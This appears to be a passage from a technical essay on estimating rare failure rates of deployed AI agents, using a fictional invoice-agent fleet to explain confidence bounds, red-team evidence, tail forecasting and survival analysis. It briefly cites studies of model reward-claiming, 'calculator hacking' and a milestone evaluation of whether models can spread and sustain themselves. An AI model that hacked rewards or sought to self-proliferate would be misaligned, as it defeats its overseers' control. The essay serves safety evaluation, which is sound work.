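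Survey statisticians adjust for clustering with a *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be about as informative. Each invoice agent contributes 30 days, so a correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.9. The 6,000 agent-days are then equivalent to about 1,540 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one failure per 2,000 agent-days to about one per 500. Kaur considers this adjustment a rough approximation and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. The firm also needs to estimate the correlation, which is hard to do from a record without failures.

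Failures can cluster in time too. All 200 agents depend on the same model and the same accounting system, so one outage may make them all fail on the same day. For such outages, the firm has 30 days of observation, however many agents it runs, and 30 days without an outage are compatible with one every ten days on average.

Exact calculations need independent episodes, which can be hard to arrange. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds on the failure probability of control agents whose vendor doesn't reveal how they work. The simulator is reset to a fresh random state before each episode, so that nothing carries over from the last one. The invoice agents can't meet this condition because they keep their memories from day to day. The firm could instead treat each agent's whole month as one trial. With 200 trials and no failures, it can be 95% confident that fewer than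 1.5% of such agents fail in their first 30 days. This bound holds even if an agent's days are correlated, as long as the agents are independent of each other and representative of the fleet.

Failures and trials also have to be counted in the same unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but reported the count by prompt. The card adds that one of the four prompts produced a bad answer in about half of its responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses (0.3 to 3.1%, with 95% confidence), but can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

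### When one failure outweighs a clean record

Besides computing an upper bound, one can interpret a clean record by asking how much it should change someone's mind. Kaur does this for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses under a fixed testing budget.

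Kaur's main example compares the hypothesis that the model has a harm rate of *p* with the hypothesis that its rate is *p*/2. The probability of a result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours the first over the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If no harm occurs in *n* trials, the ratio is [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

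The table shows how much the odds change after 520 trials, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful prompts. Kaur gives the figures in bits, and the table shows them as factors.

| Higher rate (the other is half of it) | Effect of a clean record | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 6.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
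| 0.5% | 3.7 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.8 times in favour of the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.5 times in favour of the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times in favour of the lower rate | 1.95 times in favour of the higher rate |

If the higher rate is 1%, 520 trials should produce about five failures, so a clean record is strong evidence against that rate. If the higher rate is 0.01%, the record will almost certainly be clean under either hypothesis, so a clean record changes the odds very little. A single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, because a failure is about twice as likely under that rate, however rare failures are.

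A clean record and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%. Kaur correctly concludes that the clean record is stronger evidence above this rate and weaker evidence below it. Above about 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate, because one would have expected more failures under the higher one. Both results are then reassuring, and the clean record is the stronger of the two.

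For the invoice firm's 6,000 agent-days, the crossing is at about one failure per 8,700 agent-days. The clean June record reduces the odds of a rate of one failure per 1,000 agent-days versus one per 2,000 by a factor of 20. It reduces the odds of a rate of one per 100,000 versus one per 200,000 by only 3%.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each mistake would be and on the prior odds. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a record without failures has to change the odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 trials at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. With a maximum of 100,000 trials, such a record cannot change the odds by even a factor of two if the failure rate is below about 0.0014%.

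A better test can get around this limit. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign by skilled testers has a 90% chance of provoking harm from an unsafe model and a 10% chance from an acceptable one. One such campaign that provokes no harm is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time with both models is useless for telling them apart. The firm has to count a whole campaign as one trial, because the testers base each attempt on the results of the last.

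The ceiling also depends on which hypotheses are being compared. A single confirmed failure disproves the hypothesis that the failure is impossible, whatever the sample size. If the firm only needs to know whether an agent can pay a fraudulent account, one reproducible case is enough.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a firm can measure how close its agents came to failing, it may be able to estimate the rate of a failure it has never seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this for single queries to a language model. The same query can produce different answers, so each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, called its *elicitation probability*. One can estimate this probability by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly from the model if the behaviour is a particular piece of text. A query that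 has never produced a bad answer may still have an elicitation probability of 0.1% or 0.001%, and knowing that probability helps the firm estimate its risk.

The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the evaluation set and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.
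2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score above it. If the theory applies, the points lie close to a straight line.
3. Extend the line to the size of the deployment. The score that one query in 100,000 exceeds is a forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −log *p* falls by a quarter as the number of queries rises tenfold. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000.

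Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

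The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the evaluation set is large enough to show the shape of the tail. The second assumption is especially doubtful if the most dangerous queries are of a kind missing from the evaluation set.

Later tests had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) split 7,725 harmful queries at random, used 30% to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and found the predictions reliable. This test was fairly easy because the queries were made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. Almost every question would have had paraphrases in both parts, so a dangerous kind of query was unlikely to be missing from the 30% used for prediction.

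*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) measures the probability that a model begins its response with an offensive word when given real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen to illustrate a large error. Chance errors in the method tend to make its forecasts too high, so they can't easily explain eleven results in the other direction. The paper shows that forecasts come out too low if the risk rises faster in the tail than the line does, or if deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of input that the evaluation set lacks. It proposes training models to make the forecasts more accurate. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and the opening word of a response is a narrow measure of harm, so the errors may be different for an agent's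 actions.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages instead of extrapolating. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each stage keeps the top tenth, the third stage reaches the most extreme thousandth. They could estimate the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. However, this probability applies to artificial prompts made from a model's vocabulary, and they warn against interpreting it as a rate in deployment.

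Williams and colleagues simulate deployment more closely by having the new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older model, then counting the misbehaviour. Their predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, for which they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. The method doesn't extrapolate, so it is unlikely to detect very rare failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

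The invoice firm could use these methods by running each June invoice 100 times in a copy of its system and recording how often the agent chooses the wrong account. This might reveal dangerous invoices that the agent handled correctly the first time. It would reveal much less about failures that need a month of accumulated memory, unless the copy reproduced the agent's memory as it was on the day each invoice arrived.

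### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

Some systems must fail so rarely that demonstrating their reliability would take an impractically long period of operation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument about aircraft software. A common requirement for such software is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously.

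Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who starts with no useful information about the failure rate and then sees no failures for some period has only about a 50% chance of seeing none in the next period of the same length. A month without failures therefore gives little assurance about the following year.

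Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show with 95% confidence that a catastrophic error happens less than once in ten years across its fleet, the invoice firm would have to watch the whole fleet for 30 years without seeing one.

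One reply is that a firm usually has some information before it starts. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the earlier calculations for cars ignored everything known before the road tests. It combines that knowledge with the test results using conservative Bayesian inference, a method designed to avoid optimistic assumptions.

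Suppose that before June the invoice firm is 90% sure that its agents fail only once per 100,000 agent-days. If the alternative is one failure per 1,000, June's clean record reduces the probability of that alternative from 10% to 0.03%. If the alternative is one per 10,000, the probability falls only to 6%, because agents with that rate would often get through June without failing. A conservative analysis assigns the remaining 10% to whichever failure rate makes the expected rate after the clean record highest. That is about one failure per 5,500 agent-days, which is high enough to matter but leaves a fair chance of no failures in June. Even then, the expected rate after the clean record is about one failure per 60,000 agent-days, whereas the rule of three could only exclude rates above one per 2,000.

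Most of this improvement comes from the initial 90%, so the firm needs good grounds for it. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify prior confidence strong enough to support claims of extreme reliability. The best grounds are probably features of the system that make a failure impossible or harmless whatever the agent does. Bracciale and colleagues attribute their clean pilot partly to the network, which keeps each customer's traffic separate, so an agent's mistake couldn't spread to other customers. The invoice firm could use ordinary software to block payments to any account that a person hasn't approved. It could test that software directly, and would then need to observe the agents much less to be confident that they won't pay a fraudster.

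## When many short observations cannot replace a long one

If the hazard is constant, watching 200 agents for 30 days is as informative as watching 100 agents for 60 days. If the hazard changes with an agent's age, or the failure takes weeks to develop, the two designs can give very different results. Adding agents makes estimates more precise for the ages the window covers, but provides no direct evidence about later ages.

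### Failures that start late

If every invoice agent first fails on day 45, the firm will see no failures in a 30-day window, whether it starts 200 fresh agents or 20,000. The larger fleet would run for 600,000 agent-days without a failure, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of one failure per 200,000 agent-days. If the agents go on to fail every 45 days, that bound is more than 4,000 times too low, because the rule assumes a constant hazard. If the firm instead watched 130 agents for 46 days, it would see all of them fail, with slightly less exposure than its original 6,000 agent-days.

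In practice the day of the first failure would vary, so adding agents would help somewhat. If that day follows a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of five, about one agent in 740 fails by day 30. With 200 agents, the firm has a 24% chance of seeing at least one failure. With 20,000, it should see about 27. It would then know that the fault exists but would estimate a rate of one failure per 22,000 agent-days, which is still about 500 times too low. The best clue would be the timing, since most of the 27 failures would come in the last three days of the window.

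The Weibull curve can be used to calculate how many more agents are needed to make up for a shorter window. The chance that *n* agents all run for *T* days without a failure is exp(−*n*(*T*/*s*)^κ), so two designs are equally likely to reveal a failure if *nT*^κ is the same for both. Halving the window therefore requires 2^κ times as many agents. With a constant hazard (κ = 1), the firm could replace 200 agents for 30 days with 400 for 15 days. With κ = 3, it would need 1,600 agents, and with κ = 10, which means that most agents first fail at about the same age, more than 200,000. If the hazard falls with age, shorter windows need fewer agent-days in total. With κ = 0.5, 283 agents for 15 days are enough.

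*Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) reports three runs of a simulation with five agents, each meant to last 52 simulated weeks. Two runs finished, but the third stopped when the prompt for week 51 reached the limit on how much text the model could take in. The three runs completed 154 weeks in total. Fifteen runs of ten weeks would have covered almost as many weeks, but would probably have missed this late failure. They might still have shown the prompt growing, and if the growth was steady, someone could have used it to predict roughly when the prompt would reach the limit.

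### Failures that return at regular intervals

Now suppose that the agents are already in service, that each one fails every 45 days, and that they are at random points in this cycle when the window opens. A window of *W* days includes a failure of a given agent with probability *W*/45, for *W* up to 45. The window can include two failures only if it is longer than 45 days, and the probability is then (*W* − 45)/45, which reaches 1 at 90 days.

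| Length of window | No failure | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 45 days | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 days | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In 30 days no agent fails twice, so engineers will probably file each failure as a one-off. But the firm can rule out a constant hazard by looking at all 200 agents together, because a constant hazard with the same average rate would lead about 29 of them to fail at least twice.

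The firm still can't tell whether each agent fails every 45 days or only once, perhaps when it processes its first credit note. In either case, no agent would fail twice in a 30-day record, however many agents the firm adds. Watching 100 agents for 60 days takes the same exposure and would distinguish the two cases, because about 33 of the agents would fail twice if failures recur every 45 days.

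These results depend on the agents' cycles being independent. If they are, the chance that a 30-day window misses the failure in all 200 agents is (1/3)²⁰⁰, or practically zero. If the agents instead share a password that expires every 45 days, they all fail together, and the chance of missing the failure is one in three however many agents the firm has.

If the firm knows when a shared trigger will occur, it can choose a window that includes that date. A window from 30 June to 31 July is two days longer than the original one in June, but it contains two month ends instead of one. Adding another week would let the firm see how the agents handle the invoices that arrive after the second month end.

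### Patterns that need a long record of one agent

A multi-episode pattern whose last event comes 21 days after its first fits inside an observation window only if it starts at least 21 days before the window closes. A 120-day window therefore has 99 usable starting days. Four separate 30-day windows have nine each, or 36 in total, so they contain little more than a third as many complete patterns for the same total observation time.

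The same subtraction weakens the evidence from the firm's clean record. Its 200 agents provide 6,000 agent-days, but only 1,800 of these are usable starting days, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of one such pattern per 600 agent-days instead of one per 2,000. The record gives no bound for a pattern that takes 30 days or more.

Some firms may watch an agent continuously but review its records one month at a time, so they miss patterns that cross from one month into the next. Overlapping windows solve this. For a 21-day pattern, each 30-day window should start nine days after the previous one, so that neighbouring windows share 21 days. Eleven such windows cover 120 days and have 11 × 9 = 99 usable starting days, the same as one 120-day window. However, reviewers must read 330 days of records instead of 120.

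The overlap has to be at least as long as the pattern. With the same schedule, the firm would catch only five-ninths of 25-day patterns. Overlapping windows also need a continuous record of the same agent, so they can't fix a study of four different agents observed for a month each.

### Dividing 6,000 agent-days

The table compares four ways to allocate the same exposure. The first column of results is for fresh agents, and the second is for agents at random points in a 45-day cycle.

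| Design | Agents seen to fail if the first failure is on day 45 | Agents seen to fail at least twice if failures recur every 45 days | Usable starting days for a 21-day pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 agents for 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 agents for 30 days | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| 100 agents for 60 days | 100 | 33 | 3,900 |
| 50 agents for 120 days | 50 | 50 | 4,950 |

The last design does well on all three, but 50 agents are even less likely than 200 to include one with a fault that affects one agent in a thousand. A firm concerned about both kinds of failure could split its exposure, for example by watching 100 agents for 30 days and another 25 for 120 days.

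*Transect* (2026) points out that running agents in parallel can produce more transcripts to check in the same time, and that interactions between the agents can make events harder to follow. Suppose the firm's reviewers can read 6,000 episodes a month. With 20,000 agents, they could read only 1% of the episodes, so they would expect to detect no more failures than with 200 agents, even if the failure had a constant hazard. An automated monitor avoids this limit if it can recognise the failure.

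### Watching agents of different ages

A firm that can't wait 90 days may already have agents that old. If it staggered their start dates, so that the ages of its 200 agents are spread evenly from 0 to 90 days on 1 June, about 67 of them will pass their 45th day during the month and show the fault.

Demographers calculate life expectancy in a similar way, by combining one year's death rates at every age, without following anyone from birth to death. If the failure rate in June is 1% for the firm's agents in their first month of service, 5% for those in their second and 20% for those in their third, a new agent should have about a 75% chance (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80) of getting through three months without failing.

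This assumes that the new agents will age as the old ones did. If the firm replaced its memory software 40 days ago, no agent has used the new software for longer than that, and the oldest agents may not show how the new ones will age. The old agents are also the ones that survived, and the firm has to correct for that. The firm still watches each agent for only 30 days, so it can't see a longer pattern or two failures of the same agent 45 days apart.

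### Compressing months into hours

A firm can also feed an agent months of recorded events quickly. In Jin and colleagues' tests, a simulated clock moves forward only when the agent waits, and the agent can see only material available at that point in the recording. They used material from after 1 March 2026, later than the models' known training data, to reduce the risk that a model already knew what would happen. They also describe FutureSim, which replays 90 days of news one day at a time.

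The invoice firm could replay 90 days of old invoices in the same way. The fault would appear in the replay if it depends on the number of episodes or on the date given to the agent, but a fast replay would miss it if it depends on elapsed real time, as the 787's power fault did.

A replay also becomes less realistic once the agent does something that would have changed later events. This matters little for an agent that reads the news. But if an invoice agent underpays a supplier during a replay, the supplier won't send a reminder, and later emails in the recording may refer to a payment that the agent never made.

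The simulated clock of Jin and colleagues also leaves out the time the model takes to respond. They consider this acceptable because their agents act rarely, but such a replay would hide failures caused by slow responses during busy periods. Running 1,000 agents through the same recording doesn't add new outside events. The firm would have 1,000 observations of how agents handle one quarter, with the same three month-ends.

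Generated histories give the tester more control. The program used by Zhu and colleagues can generate about 240 sessions, and it produces exactly the same history each time it runs with the same settings, so a tester can change one thing, such as the number of times a value is revised, and keep the rest fixed.

Testers can therefore speed up a failure, much as engineers run a component at high temperature to make it wear out sooner. If price lists arrive monthly, the agent whose memory search returns ten entries would take about eleven months to fail. A tester who supplied eleven lists in consecutive sessions, one per session, might see the failure within an hour. This assumes that the number of price lists causes the failure, not the other material that accumulates between them. The tester could check this by varying the amount of other material. If the failure always starts with the eleventh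 list, the assumption is probably sound.

Zhu and colleagues do not claim that their generated histories cover the full range of real users' behaviour. They accept this loss of realism because gradual deterioration is probably hard to measure in the noisy records of real deployments.

Replays and generated histories usually run in a copy of the agent's environment, and the fault may lie in something the copy leaves out. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined silent failures in one agent system in production. Ordinary coding errors were found quickly. The failures that lasted for weeks arose where no test ran, such as in the system's deployment, the operating system's policies, and the checks on the monitoring itself. People reading the system's output found about 70% of the silent failures, while software tests found almost none. That figure understates how much the tests caught,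 because any fault they caught never became a silent failure. Still, a fast test in a copy of this system could easily have missed the failures that lasted longest.

### Starting from a prepared state

The firm could also save time by loading a new agent with a copy of a 44-day-old agent's memory. If the fault depends on the memory, the new agent should fail the next day.

Prepared states also help when an agent rarely reaches the point at which a failure could happen. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes tests of agents on security tasks in which Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared bad at reusing an earlier state, mostly because it had failed to reach that state. Similarly, if no invoice agent accepted fraudulent bank details, a clean record contains no evidence about whether one would later have paid the fraudster.

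The *milestone method*, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates the probability of a rare chain of events by multiplying the success rates of its steps, each measured from a prepared state. The horizon residual does the same for the stages of a long task. Success means completing a step, even if the chain leads to something the tester wants to prevent. Suppose a fraud requires an invoice agent to make four mistakes in order, each with a probability of 10%. The chain has a probability of one in 10,000, so the firm would need about 30,000 complete runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With 100 runs from each of the four starting points, the firm could estimate that probability to within roughly a factor of three.

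*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found that the method can give estimates that are too low. The paper compared the method's estimates with the results of 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer mattered, it fell outside for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success. The agents could reach the right answer without passing all the milestones in the prescribed order. The tasks were also unusually sequential, so the error could be larger in ordinary work. A firm that uses the method to estimate the risk of fraud could therefore conclude that the risk is lower than it is.

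### What forty failed attempts can rule out

A deployed agent can often try again after it fails. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) show that the risk then depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress between attempts. They reanalyse tests in which Phuong and colleagues gave two Gemini models a task with four milestones, part of an evaluation of whether models could spread and sustain themselves. Each model made ten attempts at each milestone, starting from a prepared state, and failed all forty.

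Suppose an evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failed attempts (each a single try at one milestone) support this claim for up to 169 further attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only ten further attempts.

The calculation starts with the highest success rate compatible with the record. If the agent has the same chance *p* of passing each milestone, it fails forty times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. That probability falls to 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%, so the evaluator can't rule out a success rate that high.

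- **If a failure erases all progress**, the agent needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. In *B* attempts, there are *B* − 3 points at which such a run could start, so the chance of completing the task is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.00006. This reaches the 1% limit at 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer raises the number to 185.
- **If the agent keeps its progress**, it needs four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

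An agent that keeps its progress and has a success rate of 8.8% would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. The same forty failures can therefore support a claim that the agent is very unlikely to complete the task, but they can also be compatible with near-certain completion.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the chance of completing four milestones in a million attempts is at most one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests if failures erase progress, and about 16 million if they don't. Doubling the number of attempts increases the number of tests required by about 19% in the first case and doubles it in the second.

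Agents with a lasting memory are probably closer to the second case. If an invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details and then fails to make a payment, the new details may still be on file the next day. At one attempt a day, it would use up its ten attempts in ten days. The firm could reduce both the risk and the amount of testing it needs by automatically undoing unapproved changes after each episode.

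All these numbers depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*. Under this assumption, an agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Their tests don't check the assumption. It fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the prepared state is harder to work from than the states the agent reaches on its own.

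Multiplying the success rates of single steps also fails if the attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose 10% of invoice agents have a faulty instruction that makes them pass every step of a fraud, while the others pass none. If each test used a randomly chosen agent, the success rate at each step would be 10%, and multiplying would give a 1% chance of passing two steps in a row. The real chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first step always passes the second.

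In ChainSWE, agents did worse when working on top of their own earlier changes. A tidy memory written by an engineer could similarly hide a fault that an agent's own untidy memory would trigger. The invoice firm should copy the memories of real agents that have been running for 44 days, and let some of those agents continue. If the continuing agents fail much more often than agents started from the copies, the firm shouldn't rely on the prepared states.

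## Estimating failure rates from records the window has cut off

When the window closes, the firm has to estimate a failure rate from an incomplete record. Averaging the observed gaps between failures can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose each of the 200 invoice agents has a constant hazard of failure, with an average of 45 days between failures. The gaps that start and end inside the 30-day window average only about nine days.

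The reason is that a gap of *x* days fits inside the window only if it starts in the first 30 − *x* days. A one-day gap has 29 days in which to start, a 25-day gap has five, and a 40-day gap has none. The frequency of recorded gaps of length *x* is therefore proportional to (30 − *x*)e^(−*x*/45), and their average length is

∫₀³⁰ *x*(30 − *x*)e^(−*x*/45) d*x* ÷ ∫₀³⁰ (30 − *x*)e^(−*x*/45) d*x*.

With *a* = 30/45, this equals 45 × [(*a* + 2)e^(−*a*) + *a* − 2] / [e^(−*a*) + *a* − 1], or 45 × 0.0358/0.1801 = 8.9 days.

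Dividing the total exposure by the number of failures avoids the error. The firm should expect 133 failures in 6,000 agent-days, or about 45 days per failure. *Product-limit estimators of the gap time distribution of a renewal process* (Gill and Keiding, 2010) distinguishes four kinds of record that a window can produce. The table shows how the 6,000 agent-days divide among them.

| Record | Expected number | Average length | Agent-days |
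|---|---|---|---|
| From one failure to the next | 36 | 8.9 days | 322 |
| From the last failure to the end of the window | 97 | 13.3 days | 1,299 |
| From the start of the window to the first failure | 97 | 13.3 days | 1,299 |
| Whole window without a failure | 103 | 30 days | 3,080 |

An average of the complete gaps uses only 5% of the exposure and leaves out every long gap.

The firm could also make the opposite error by taking the gap each agent was in on 1 June and following it until it ended. Those gaps would average 90 days, because a long gap is more likely than a short one to include any given date.

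Exposure divided by failures gives a single average, which is enough if the hazard is constant. The methods below also show how failures depend on an agent's age or on the time since its last failure. They all assume the firm has found every failure in the window.

### Time to the first failure

The *Kaplan–Meier method* estimates the share of agents that reach age *t* without failing:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ), over all failure ages *t*ᵢ up to *t*.

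Here *d*ᵢ is the number of agents that first fail at age *t*ᵢ, and *n*ᵢ is the number at risk, meaning those under observation at that age that hadn't failed before then. A censored agent counts in *n*ᵢ through its last day of observation.

Agents already running when the window opens need *late entry*, meaning they count in *n*ᵢ only from their age on that day. The next table has eight agents whose old logs show no failure before June.

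| Agent | Age on 1 June | Age at first failure or end of window | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | No failure |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | Failed |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | No failure |
| 4 | 20 | 35 | Failed |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | No failure |
| 6 | 30 | 48 | Failed |
| 7 | 33 | 63 | No failure |
| 8 | 40 | 46 | Failed |

When agent 2 fails at age 12, only agents 1, 2 and 3 are at risk, because the others were already older than that on 1 June.

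| Age at failure | Agents at risk | Share without a failure | The same share if one ignores late entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 2/3 = 67% | 88% |
| 35 | 5 | 67% × 4/5 = 53% | 73% |
| 46 | 4 | 53% × 3/4 = 40% | 55% |
| 48 | 3 | 40% × 2/3 = 27% | 36% |

The last column treats all eight agents as if the firm had watched them since their first day. This makes the early days look too safe, because an agent that failed then would not be in the table.

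Late entry also corrects for the absence of agents like C, which failed and left service before June, provided that agents of a given age had the same hazard then as they do now. But the estimate can be imprecise at ages at which few agents were observed. One failure among three agents lowered it by a third. The curve also ends at the highest age observed.

Calculating the mean time to first failure requires the whole curve, which the window usually cuts off. The firm can instead report the *restricted mean*, which is the area under the curve up to a chosen age. For the first 45 days, the area is 12 × 1 + 23 × 0.67 + 10 × 0.53 = 32.7, so an agent works for an average of 32.7 of its first 45 days before its first failure. The firm should choose the age limit before it sees the results, and state it with the estimate.

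*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies these methods to 84,540 runs in which a model could end the episode by claiming a reward. It reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. The paper numbers its steps from 0 to 19, so it probably measured the area under the survival curve up to step 19. If the area extended to step 20, the runs that never ended in a claim, about 82% of the total, would alone contribute 16.49 steps, which is more than the reported mean.

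The paper also reports a median time of 17 steps. This can't be a Kaplan–Meier median, the step by which half of all runs have ended in a claim, because fewer than a fifth ever did. It can't be the median among the runs with a claim either, because the restricted mean implies that those claims came after fewer than five steps on average. Perhaps it is an average of medians from the study's many experimental conditions. When most runs are censored, the share that survived and the restricted mean are safer to report.

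The paper's hazard model is more informative because it can compare conditions despite the censoring. Telling the AI model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of a claim at each step by 8.65.

### How far a naive average can be out

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store the result of several reasoning steps and reuse it in one step. When the underlying facts change, the stored memory starts to produce wrong answers. Two of the rules they tested, modelled on the memory systems ExpeL and ACE, count a memory's successes and failures and retire it when the balance gets too low.

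One simulation study measured how many times an agent used a stale memory before a rule retired it, in 150 streams of 200,000 queries. Many stale memories were still in use when their stream ended.

| Rule | Stale memories | Still in use at the end | Naive mean delay | Restricted mean within 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL-style | 1,954 | 63.5% | 363 uses | 3,014 uses |
| ACE-style | 1,865 | 53.6% | 366 uses | 2,569 uses |

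The naive mean is calculated as if the rule had retired each memory still in use on the date of its last recorded use. The restricted means, which are based on Kaplan–Meier curves, are seven to eight times as long as the naive mean.

Dividing the total number of uses by the number of retirements would not have been enough to correct this. If the naive means cover the same memories as the rest of the table, the result is about 1,000 uses for the ExpeL-style rule and 800 for the ACE-style rule. Both are about a third of the restricted mean, because the chance of retirement falls over time. Under the ExpeL-style rule, the Kaplan–Meier estimate gives a stale memory a 50% chance of retirement within 375 uses, but some memories lasted for thousands. A memory that was right for a long time has built up credit, which it must lose before the rule retires it. If it is still right more than half the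 time, it tends to gain more credit and the rule may never retire it.

Zhou and colleagues also compared these rules with one that weighs each failure and success by how strongly it suggests that the memory is stale. Their full system tests a memory before relying on it, so it had only 212 stale memories, and these were of a different kind. They therefore replayed the same 156 stale memories under all three rules. The two counting rules left about half of them in use at the end, while the weighted rule left 2%. The restricted means were 4,069 and 3,949 uses for the counting rules and 67 for the weighted rule.

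The common set excluded 65 memories that at least one rule retired before they became stale. Including these with a delay of zero hardly changed the ratio of about 60, which makes the result more convincing. The estimates for individual models are less reliable. For one model with 11 stale memories, a single memory still in use raised the weighted rule's restricted mean to 942 uses, compared with 44 to 92 for the other four models.

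### Repeated failures

The Kaplan–Meier method ignores everything that happens after an agent's first failure. The *mean cumulative function* gives the average number of failures per agent up to age *t*:

*M*(*t*) = Σ *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ, over all failure ages *t*ᵢ up to *t*.

Now *d*ᵢ includes repeated failures, and *n*ᵢ includes every agent under observation at that age, whether or not it has failed before. Suppose that on 1 June the firm has 100 new agents, 60 agents that are 30 days old, and 40 agents that are 60 days old, and watches all of them for 30 days.

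| Age | Agents observed | Failures | Failures per agent | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Days 31–60 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Days 61–90 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 1.60 |

The firm should expect 1.6 failures per agent in the first 90 days. Dividing the exposure by the 86 failures gives one failure per 70 agent-days, or 1.3 in 90 days. That average is too low because most of the observed agents are young, and it doesn't show that failures become more frequent with age.

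The mean cumulative function doesn't require an agent's failures to be independent. To estimate its uncertainty, the firm can repeatedly draw random samples of whole agents from its data and recalculate the function each time. But the function is only an average, so a value of 1.6 could mean that most agents fail once or twice, or that a tenth of them fail 16 times each.

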